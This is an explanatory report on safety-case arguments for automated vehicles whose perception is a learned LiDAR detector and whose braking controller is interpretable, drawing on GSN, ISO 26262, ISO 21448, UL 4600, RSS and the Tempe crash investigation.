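# Building safety cases for AI systems in which only part of the pipeline is interpretable

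## The pipeline, the safety case and the standards

Many AI systems that act in the physical world combine a component trained on data with software that people wrote. In an automated car, a neural network turns camera images or laser measurements into a description of the road, and conventional software uses that description to decide when to steer or brake. Engineers can read the conventional software line by line, but they can't read the network that way because it consists of a very large number of numerical weights, none of which represents a reason for the network's output.

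A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers, independent assessors and regulators use safety cases to decide whether a system should go into service. When only part of the system is interpretable, good evidence for that part is fairly easy to get, but many of the ways the system could cause an accident begin in the other part.

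In this report, the pipeline is the whole chain from sensors to actuators such as brakes. The perception stage is the learned part, which produces a description of the surroundings, and the controller uses that description to choose actions. The interface is the set of named quantities that perception passes to the controller. A black box is a component whose outputs engineers can test but whose structure does not show them why it produces those outputs.

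### The example: a stopped car ahead

The running example is a self-driving car on a road where another car has stopped ahead. The engineers who devised ISCaP, a safety-case template discussed below, called this scenario "Stopped Car Ahead", and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses it.

1. A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Many times a second it delivers a cloud of points in three dimensions. Each cloud is one frame.
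2. An object detector, which is a neural network, takes the cloud and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a label such as "car".
3. A tracker matches boxes from one frame to the next and works out how fast each object is moving. If the detector misses the car in one frame, the tracker keeps the car on its list. After a set number of misses in a row it drops the car.
4. A braking rule compares the distance to the nearest stopped car in the lane with the distance the vehicle needs in order to stop, and commands the brakes when the gap becomes too small.

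A simple version of the rule is to brake if d ≤ vt + v²/(2b) + m, where d is the distance to the stopped car, v the vehicle's own speed, t the delay before the brakes act, b the deceleration they can deliver and m a safety margin. Anyone with school physics can check it. The tracker in this example is also hand-written, so an engineer can look up how many misses it tolerates. It therefore belongs with the controller in a safety case, and the interface is the detector's list of boxes. The detector is the black box. Engineers can run it on a million recorded frames and count the cars it misses, but they cannot trace a miss to a line of code.

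Real vehicles may also have learned components after the detector. The typical architecture in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight vision components, which feed modules for data fusion and localisation. Those modules and the planner may also be learned. In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and note that developers can build these functions from conventional components, learned ones or a mixture. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has to go through the pipeline and mark which parts are learned, rather than assume that everything after the detector is readable.

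### Interpretable components and explained ones

The braking rule is interpretable because the vehicle computes the same formula that a reviewer reads. Researchers also call interpretable models "glass-box" models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) lists linear regression and decision trees among them and calls their explanations "lossless".

A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate procedure run after training to account for a model that stays opaque. For the LiDAR detector, it might be a heat map of the laser points that most influenced a box. Another common method, which *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes, is to train a surrogate model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce the network's predictions, and then read the tree. The tree may match the network on nearly every input but differ on one that leads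 to a crash.

The same insurance paper repeats computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that high-stakes uses call for interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations added. The paper also cites a comparison in which interpretable models predicted criminal reoffending as well as opaque ones did. In that task, the inputs are already named facts about a person. A LiDAR detector starts from raw points, and nobody has managed to define a car in terms of points. So designers keep the network, and the practical question is how much an explanation of it is worth.

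Opinions differ on how useful post-hoc explanations are. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends them but says they give "mere approximations" of a black box's reasoning. It also reports a 2022 finding that explanations may fail to reveal spurious correlations, accidental patterns in the data that a model has come to rely on. Yet the National Academies want explanation tools for that purpose, so that engineers can see which regions of an image drove a classification. They also recommend mutation tests, in which engineers change an image's background and check whether the output changes. The two positions are compatible if testers use heat maps only to decide what to test and rely on mutation tests for evidence, but the detector remains a black box either way.

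### Claims, strategies and evidence

A safety case starts from one overall claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. The usual way to draw the result is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body. In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and drawn as a rectangle. A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, describes how smaller goals support a larger one. A "solution", drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and they may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. Statements of context, assumptions and justifications go at the side.

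Here is a four-node argument for the example:

- **Goal G1:** The vehicle hits stopped cars no more often than the agreed limit allows.
- **Strategy S1:** Argument over the vehicle's response to a stopped car.
- **Goal G2:** The rule commands the brakes in time whenever the tracker reports a stopped car in the lane.
- **Solution Sn1:** Verification report for the braking rule.

G1 does not follow, even if the report is flawless and G2 is true. If the detector misses the car for long enough, the tracker has nothing to report, so G2 stays true while the vehicle drives into the car. Drawing the argument makes this gap easy to find, but the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

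An author can best close this gap by adding a goal about the detector, with its own evidence. Until that evidence exists, the author marks the goal with a hollow diamond, the GSN symbol for an undeveloped line of argument. GSN also permits the author to attach the assumption "The tracker reports every stopped car in time" to S1, but it defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, so the hardest part of the case would have no evidence to support it.

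Published safety cases have had the same gap. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier template for autonomous systems with two sample claims, that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that an image detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. Salay and colleagues call the missing piece a linking argument and provide a template for it, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

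They define a misperception as any frame in which C(x) ≠ T(x), where T(x) is the perception task's correct output for input x and C(x) is the output of the component performing the task. Many misperceptions are harmless. Missing a distant car may not matter, but missing a nearby one may be hazardous. The linking argument has to identify the dangerous misperceptions and bound how often they occur.

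Salay and colleagues also adopt a rule from the computer scientist John Rushby that every step inside the argument should be deductive, so that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. Generalising from test results, which is never certain, should happen only at the bottom, where evidence supports a claim directly. The four-node example breaks this rule at S1.

### How a system without faults can be unsafe

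The detector can miss a car without malfunctioning. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics, is a poor fit for this kind of failure because it concerns functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour, whether the cause is a failed chip or a programming mistake. In the introduction to a companion standard, ISO 21448, ISO (2022) explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. If the detector overlooks a dark car in heavy rain while running the weights its developers trained, on hardware with no defect, it has followed its design, but the design was not good enough.

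ISO 21448 was written for such cases. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from what ISO calls functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign it omits, or a performance limit, such as the range of a sensor. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The circumstance that leads to such a mistake is called a triggering condition, and much of SOTIF work involves searching for these conditions.

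In the example pipeline, the causes of harm divide up like this:

| What happens | Kind of cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error corrupts the list of boxes | Fault | ISO 26262 |
| The detector misses a dark car in heavy rain | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| The rule ignores a car standing half in the lane, because nobody wrote that case down | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |
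| An attacker alters the detector's software | Security attack | ISO/SAE 21434 |

ISO concedes that one could call a functional insufficiency a kind of systematic fault. But repairing a fault brings the system back to its design, while addressing an insufficiency requires changing the design or restricting where and when the system operates.

The car standing half in the lane also shows that a readable controller can be unsafe even when perception makes no errors. McDermid and colleagues therefore prescribe two separate analyses. The first covers errors in the system's model of the world that could lead to hazardous decisions, and the second covers decisions that would be undesirable even if that model were perfect. Readability helps a great deal with the second, provided the reviewer thinks of the case the controller omits.

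### Why perception is the hard part

A reviewer can check the braking rule against its written specification, but a learned component has no such document. Its specification, as the National Academies put it, is a set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of images and laser readings, so safety depends on the network giving sensible outputs for inputs that lie between the examples. Verification has to rely on testing, because methods for proving that a network withstands certain small changes to an image do not scale to large networks, and it is unclear how anyone would state formally that an image contains a car.

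Testing will turn up errors, which have several causes. Distant objects, darkness, rain and fog make the signal ambiguous. Training data has gaps, and the people who label it sometimes draw a box in the wrong place or leave one out. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common situations over rare ones. The network may also learn the wrong cue. Developers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the design has to allow for this.

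Errors that no test set contains are even harder to address. New kinds of vehicle and obstacle keep appearing on the roads. A safeguard that detects novel objects may fail, because a network learns to represent only the features its training task required and so may represent an unfamiliar object much like a familiar one. The check that the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds it was designed for) may depend on the same error-prone sensing. The whole approach is valid only if the training data varied in every way that will matter after deployment, and the National Academies find that nobody can check this beforehand. Better networks lower the error rate but do not supply the missing specification, so better detectors alone will not close the gap in the four-node argument.

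### UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and the current editions

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 each deal with a class of causes, while UL 4600 deals with the safety case as a whole. Its scope covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision, including the effects of misleading sensor data and biased training data (UL, 2023). A developer can use conformance to the two ISO standards to support that argument. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the standard as "technology-neutral and non-prescriptive", and the standard's scope excludes how much risk society should accept. UL 4600 therefore sets no permitted miss rate for a LiDAR detector, so the developer has to derive and defend one.

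ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is narrower. It covers the AI elements inside a vehicle, chiefly those built with machine learning, and the properties of those elements that can support a safety claim. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready.

As of December 2026, the first edition of ISO 21448, from 2022, is still in force. ISO lists it as due for revision, and according to ISO's project record, the second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The current edition of ISO 26262 is from 2018. The comment period on a second working draft of its vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, closed on 3 March 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 dates from December 2024, and on 7 October 2026 ISO registered projects for the first two parts of a full ISO 8800 series, covering definitions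 and concepts, and general requirements. The latest edition of UL 4600 is the third, from March 2023.

A safety case should give the year of every standard it relies on, because definitions can change between versions. ISO revised the definitions in the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 for the 2022 edition, in particular to clarify how a hazard arises.

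## Deciding what credit the interpretable controller earns

Even with a flawless verification report for the braking rule, the vehicle could hit stopped cars too often. The report still has some value, and whoever writes or assesses the safety case has to decide how much.

### Two terms in the risk

Engineers can usually prove only that a readable controller is safe if its inputs stay within stated error limits. Those limits make up the perception contract. In the stopped-car example, a hypothetical contract might require the detector to report any stopped car in the lane within 80 metres, place it within one metre of its true position, and never miss it for more than five frames in a row.

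Control theorists make claims of the same form. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) reviews a control method that guarantees safety as long as perception error stays below a fixed bound, and treats the error as the central challenge because it is an unknown function of the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines safety only for the closed loop of vehicle, controller and perception, so a claim that a controller is safe must specify the perception system that feeds it. The loop is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state from any of the stated starting states in any of the stated environments.

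The risk then splits into two terms:

1. In any hour of driving, perception either keeps the contract or breaks it. So P(hazard) = P(hazard and contract broken) + P(hazard and contract kept).
2. A hazard during a breach cannot be more likely than the breach itself. So P(hazard) ≤ P(contract broken) + P(hazard and contract kept).
3. Proving or inspecting the controller reduces only the second term. The first depends on the detector and on what it meets on the road.

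Suppose that in every 100,000 hours of driving, perception causes ten hazardous events and the controller causes one. A perfect controller would remove one event in eleven, or about 9%, while halving the perception failures would remove five, or about 45%. If the controller had instead caused 100 events, perfecting it would remove 100 of 110, or about 91%. So nobody can judge how much a proof about the controller is worth until someone has measured how often perception fails.

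The inequality is pessimistic, because many breaches do no harm. For example, the detector may miss a distant car for six frames. Engineers can tighten the bound by writing a contract that forbids only the dangerous errors. They can also redesign the controller to tolerate more errors. If the tracker keeps a car on its list for ten missed frames instead of five, the detector will break the contract less often, which lowers the first term, but the controller will sometimes brake for cars that have already driven away. The evidence that breaches are rarer has to come from tests of the detector.

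### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known readable driving rules come from researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they describe as a "white-box, interpretable, mathematical model". It turns the legal duty of care into formulas, starting from five common-sense rules:

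1. Never drive into the back of another car.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of another car.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate the shortest safe distance to a car ahead that is travelling in the same direction:

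d = max(0, vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

Here v is the vehicle's speed and u is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes at the maximum rate B while the vehicle speeds up at rate a for the whole delay t and only then brakes, at rate b. The first three terms give the distance the vehicle covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the car in front covers.

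Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites sample values of 0.3 seconds for t and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), these values give a safe distance of 59 metres to a stopped car and 34 metres to a car also travelling at 20 m/s. For a stopped car, the formula is nearly the braking rule from the running example, vt + v²/(2b) + m, with a margin m of about 3 metres to cover the acceleration during the delay.

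RSS also prescribes a "proper response" for when the distance becomes unsafe. The vehicle may accelerate at no more than a during the delay, and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction over time. The vehicle starts at a safe distance, and no collision can happen while the distance stays safe. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response restores a safe distance or stops the vehicle before contact, and the argument starts again from there.

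The theorem assumes that the car in front will not reverse or brake harder than a limit B. An engineer could set B very high for safety, but the vehicle would then treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. They promise only that the vehicle will not cause an accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from driving into it.

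The RSS theorem also depends on its inputs being true. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first describe the vehicle's planning under the assumption that the perceived state "faithfully represents the world around us". They later drop this assumption and distinguish two dangerous mistakes. In a safety-critical miss, the system takes a dangerous situation for a harmless one. In a safety-critical ghost, it sees danger where there is none and may brake hard in front of following traffic. They acknowledge that a vehicle with a provably safe policy can still cause an accident through a sensing mistake.

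### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a second-by-second record of what the system perceived and did.

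The vehicle's software predicted where an object would go from the usual goal of objects of its class and from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already seen it. If an object's class changed, the system stopped using its history. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as static. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The system might still predict a crossing if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never did so in this case.

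| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the vehicle's way |
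| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane, directly in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and an emergency rule delayed braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the vehicle hit her at 39 mph, when the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking at maximum force.

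The sensors had detected her in time for the vehicle to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres within Uber's own braking limits, which capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. But the system did not register her movement across the road, because each time it changed her classification it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown this movement.

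A reviewer could have found this problem without knowing anything about the inside of the classifier, by reading the rule about tracking history and asking what happens when the class keeps changing. The prediction starts over each time, however well the sensors locate the object. Someone writing a safety case can also learn from the rule what to put in the perception contract. If the contract covers only positions, a crash like this one belongs to the second term of the inequality, because the hazard arose while perception did what the contract required. If the contract also requires a stable class, the crash belongs to the first term, and testers know they have to measure how often the class changes.

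The rules were one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But it also correctly classified the victim as a pedestrian, at 88 metres, so the simulation does not show how much the new rules would have achieved with the old perception system.

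### What a readable controller buys

A readable controller earns credit in a safety case for four things:

- Outsiders can check the rules. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, value proofs partly because they spell out every assumption for others to scrutinise. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) goes further and uses a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to prove that the RSS rules for following another car prevent collisions. Scrutiny also turns up gaps. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found crashes that the RSS distance formula does not detect, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with no delay. The formula asks for a gap of about 6 metres,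 but the cars close by 12.5 metres before their speeds match. The original proof had assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one.
- Engineers can compute how much input error the rule tolerates. In the RSS formula, overstating the distance by two metres uses up two metres of the gap, whereas reporting a stopped car as moving at 2 m/s costs only 25 centimetres.
- Investigators can locate a fault after an incident. In the Tempe timeline, the NTSB could trace each predicted path to the rule that produced it. The same timeline gives no cause for the changes of class.
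- Engineers can trace the effect of a change. After the crash, Uber raised its limit on how fast braking may build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. If peak braking stays at 7 m/s², this shortens the stopping distance from 45 mph by about 10 metres, to 32. Retraining a detector allows no such calculation, and testers have to measure the new network again.

### What it does not buy

Above all, reading the controller does not show that the perceived state is accurate. Suppose perception reports a stopped car as moving at 20 m/s. With the sample values, the RSS formula then allows the vehicle to come within 34 metres when it needs 59, even though the controller applies the rule correctly. Calling the whole vehicle interpretable because of its braking rule would therefore mislead people about perception, the part most likely to fail.

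A set of rules may also have gaps, and the controller earns credit only in the scenarios its rules cover. According to Hasuo, engineers have to derive and prove each RSS rule for a particular driving scenario, and the number of scenarios is huge. The car standing half in the lane was one such gap, and so was Uber's missing goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

The proof also depends on assumptions about physical quantities. Koopman and colleagues point out that worn or overheated brakes reduce a vehicle's available deceleration, as does a downhill slope, or a bend, where the tyres need some of their grip for turning. The driver in front may have fitted better brakes than the formula allows for. Assuming the worst case for every quantity would make the vehicle useless on a dry, flat road, because it would keep a following distance fit for an icy hill. So even a complete proof leaves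 the second term above zero, because one of these assumptions may fail.

The last gap is that a proof usually concerns a model of the controller, while the vehicle runs compiled code. *Slow Down, Move Over* addresses this by translating the verified model into Python through steps that preserve the safety proof. Without such steps, the safety case needs separate evidence that the code does what the model does.

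### How much credit to give

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby would give a controller that relies on learned perception little credit for the safety of the whole vehicle. Their paper *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) describes a spectrum of safety cases. At the dependability end, a safety case takes no credit for learned components and relies on conventionally engineered guards around them. At the trustworthiness end, it claims full credit for the learned components because developers trained and tested them carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby stay close to the dependability end because they hold that strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, and that nobody can yet have this for a neural network.

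This view favours a readable controller as far as actions go. Bloomfield and Rushby think conventional software can often check a proposed action against explicit rules about how cars and people move. But the check also needs a model of the surroundings, and "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". They conclude that if a guard uses the same learned perception as the system it guards, engineers may be able to verify the guard but cannot assure it. They raise this objection to RSS, because a pedestrian missed by perception is also missing from the state that RSS checks. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) doubt that anyone could verify an RSS monitor, because it depends on the car's full perception system. They propose a monitor that checks selected sensor readings instead.

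Bloomfield and Rushby also use the Tempe crash as evidence, but their explanation, that the system failed to combine its sensor data properly, is incomplete. The system did keep changing its classification of the pedestrian, but the NTSB's account shows that motion data was lost because of a rule about how the system handled tracking history when the classification changed. The crash is therefore a reason to examine the controller more closely as well as to trust perception less.

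The best argument for giving the controller more credit comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who argue that planning is harder to test than perception. They propose a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than their figure for human drivers. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and a vehicle that misses the target could still easily pass. If it has on average one accident in N hours, it has at least a 13% chance of driving N hours without one. Other road users also react to what the vehicle does, so developers cannot test a new planner on old recordings, and they must start the miles again whenever they change the planning software. A simulator that predicts accidents correctly for one planner may not do so for the next. Developers can test perception on old recordings, however, by running a new detector on them and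 comparing its output with the truth. On this argument, a proof of the controller replaces the evidence that testing is least able to provide.

The argument also changes the comparison, because the 9% in the earlier illustration assumed a controller that was good and had been shown to be good. With a learned planner, the safety case may have no credible figure for the second term. Readable rules can help even here. Hasuo describes a design in which an opaque planner drives until an RSS condition is about to fail, and a simple controller then carries out the proper response. The safety proof does not depend on how the planner works. Koopman and colleagues make a similar case for using RSS as a safety envelope around components that are not fully validated.

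All this justifies generous credit for the second term. It does much less for the first, because perception is still hard to test, even on recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that directly confirming a rate of one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours would require a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars. They reduce this to about 100,000 hours only by assuming that separate sensing systems fail almost independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that assumption. Using recordings from human drivers also assumes that an automated vehicle would meet much the same scenes.

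In the safety case for the stopped car, the verification report should earn full credit for G2, the claim that the rule brakes in time whenever the tracker reports a stopped car, but no credit for the claim that the detector finds the car.

An interpretable controller can earn more credit when its inputs do not come from a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe while it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can supply its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, even if a neural network does the rest of the flying. They suggest that designers look for such arrangements early, for instance by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track so that it does not have to recognise other traffic.

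## Laying out the argument under UL 4600

A safety case for the stopped-car vehicle has to combine a proof about the braking rule with test results for the detector, in a form an assessor can check. UL 4600 provides the criteria for that check, but the developer has to write the argument.

### How the standard works

UL 4600 grew out of a meeting in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor, said, "We're standardizing the safety case." Developers may use any sensors and software, but they have to follow the standard's rules when they explain why the vehicle is safe.

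The first edition of UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), states in its scope that the safety case must cover the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety. Developers must produce certain documents, such as a log of hazards, but they may compile the hazards by any reasonable method, and the standard prescribes no overall design process.

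Each clause states a requirement and lists "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. The standard grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that developers may leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle. UL also warns that the lists are not exhaustive and that its requirements may not be sufficient, so a developer could address every prompt and still have an inadequate case.

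Developers can also deal with a prompt by excluding the condition from the operational design domain, but they then have to argue that the exclusion does not create unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a developer who excludes snow must still cover unforecast snow in the safety case, by showing that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough to be acceptable. If the developers of the vehicle in the stopped-car example exclude heavy rain because the detector misses dark cars in those conditions, they also have to show what the vehicle does when heavy rain starts halfway through a journey.

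### What it requires of perception and of assessors

The current third edition covers inaccurate simulation models as well as flawed sensor and training data. More detail is available for the draft that the standards committee voted on in December 2019, *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (Underwriters Laboratories, 2019), which is almost identical to the first edition. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss et al., 2021) reports that the draft has separate sections on sensing, perception and machine learning, and that developers must give at least the false negative and false positive rates of perception. For the LiDAR detector, a false negative is a real car that it misses, and a false positive is a box where there is no car. The second edition, from 2022, revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking, according to UL's list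 of changes.

These two rates are a weak basis for a safety claim because they count a missed distant car the same as a missed nearby one. Hoss and colleagues cite a similar objection about false positives, which vary widely in how much they affect safety. For the stopped-car vehicle, the useful figure is how often the detector violates the perception contract.

To claim conformance, a developer needs both a self-assessment by the development team and an independent assessment. Under the first edition, the independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable. Koopman, who wrote *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), explained when the second edition came out that the assessor must now examine the technical substance as well. This matters for a learned detector because an auditor who checks only that every claim has evidence could approve a case whose detector was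 tested on the wrong kind of road.

The independent assessor may work for the developer, provided the relationship is at arm's length. Developers do not have to publish the safety case, and the assessment report covers how far the case meets the requirements but not what it contains. So an outsider who knows a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 still cannot tell what credit the developer gave the readable controller.

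UL 4600 also provides for a plan for monitoring after assessment. The plan is based on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim may have become false.

### Building the argument for the stopped car

The top claim, G1, is still that the vehicle hits stopped cars at most L times per hour, where L is the agreed limit. UL 4600 does not supply L, so the developer records who chose it and why. The developer also has to describe the operational design domain, because the claim holds only there. In this example, the vehicle drives at up to 20 m/s, in daylight and without heavy rain.

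**Hazards.** The next step is to list the ways the vehicle could hit a stopped car, which determines what the contract and the braking rule have to cover. One entry is a car standing half in the lane. If it is 1.8 metres wide, it takes up 0.9 metres of the lane. Under the contract, the detector can misplace a car by one metre, which is enough to put this one outside the lane. Engineers can tighten the contract or widen the strip that the rule checks by one metre on each side. Other entries, such as worn brakes or a memory error, don't involve perception and need their own evidence.

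**The conditional claim on the controller.** This claim states that while the detector keeps its contract, the vehicle hits stopped cars at most q times per hour. The proof of the braking rule is not enough to support it, because the tracker sits between the detector and the rule. With the sample RSS values, the vehicle needs 59 metres to stop from 20 m/s, or 60 once engineers allow a metre for position error. Whether the tracker reports the car by then depends on how it handles missed frames:

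1. Suppose the LiDAR delivers ten frames a second and the tracker adds a car to its list only after two reports.
2. The contract permits five misses in a row. The first report may therefore come 0.6 seconds after the car comes within 80 metres, and the second another 0.6 seconds later.
3. In those 1.2 seconds the vehicle travels 24 metres, so the car joins the list at 56 metres, which is too late.
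4. If the engineers reduce the permitted run of misses from five to three, the two reports take at most 0.8 seconds. The car then joins the list at 64 metres, in time for the rule to act.

Under the original contract, the conditional claim would have been false even with a perfect detector test and a flawless proof of the rule. Engineers can find the mistake with simple arithmetic because the tracker is readable. The calculation also shows that G2, the claim about the braking rule, needs the condition that the tracker reports the car while it is still at least 60 metres away.

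Even after this repair, weak brakes, hardware faults and gaps in the hazard list keep q above zero.

For the perception stage, the developer claims that the detector breaks the contract at most p times per hour in the operational design domain. Only tests of the detector can support this claim. Until those tests exist, the claim keeps the hollow diamond that marks it as undeveloped.

The linking argument connects the lower claims to G1 by separating crashes during a breach from crashes while the detector keeps the contract. If each breach leads to at most one crash, G1 follows when p + q ≤ L. This argument counts every breach as a crash, and the ISCaP template offers a finer link.

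The upper part of this argument is deductive, as Rushby's rule requires. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes safety arguments as usually inductive, meaning that the premises give some grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The deductive form is useful after release because, if the vehicle's true crash rate exceeds L, at least one of the lower claims must be false, and investigators know which claims to examine.

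**Confidence in the evidence.** A separate argument gives the reasons for trusting the evidence. For the proof, it covers the reliability of the proof tool and whether the model matches the compiled code. For the detector tests, it covers the accuracy of the labels and whether the recordings represent the operational design domain. It must also show that the developers kept the test recordings separate from those used in development, a condition that Hoss and colleagues take from an industry white paper.

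The whole layout has eight goals:

| Goal | Main evidence | What readability contributes |
|---|---|---|
| G1: At most L crashes into stopped cars per hour | The goals below | Nothing directly |
| G2: The rule brakes in time if the tracker reports the car by 60 metres | Proof and code check | Makes the proof possible and lets outsiders check it |
| G3: At most q crashes per hour while the detector keeps the contract | G2, G4, G5 and G6 | Strong support, through G2 and G4 |
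| G4: The tracker reports the car by 60 metres while the detector keeps the contract | Calculation from the tracker's code | Makes the calculation possible |
| G5: The hazard log is complete enough | Hazard analysis and incident reports | Helps reviewers find gaps in the rules |
| G6: Brakes and computers perform as the proof assumes | Brake tests and ISO 26262 evidence | Nothing |
| G7: The detector breaks the contract at most p times per hour | Tests of the detector | Shows testers which errors to count, but says nothing about how often they occur |
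| G8: p + q ≤ L | Arithmetic | Nothing directly |

Readability helps most with G2 and G4. If nearly all the evidence in a safety case concerns these two goals, the assessor should examine G7 first.

### Three sets of templates

Developers do not have to start from a blank page, but the published templates cover different parts of this layout.

The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework covers the top. Its publisher, Edge Case Research, is a safety company that helped to write UL 4600. The framework's top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain, and three "pillars" support it:

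- **Live It Right** argues that the organisation has a sound safety culture and management. It forbids a developer, for example, to set low safety goals at launch on the promise that later updates will fix the bugs.
- **Engineer It Right** argues that the system is safe by design. For each hazard, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of how combinations of causes lead to the hazard, and assign a risk target to each cause.
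- **Operate It Right** argues that restrictions on use, such as avoiding school zones, are in place and that the causes in the fault trees occur no more often than expected.

Wagner and Carlan accept that a developer cannot know the crash rate before release. They propose basing the release decision on testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and feedback after release, which they call "positive trust balance". This is weak for a partly learned pipeline because good processes do not bound p, and a careful company can still have a detector that misses dark cars. The fault trees have a place for a figure on missed cars, but the published argument is mostly about processes and leaves the developer to find evidence for that figure. Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of the argument but not the templates for the supporting documents, and their framework did not yet cover cybersecurity.

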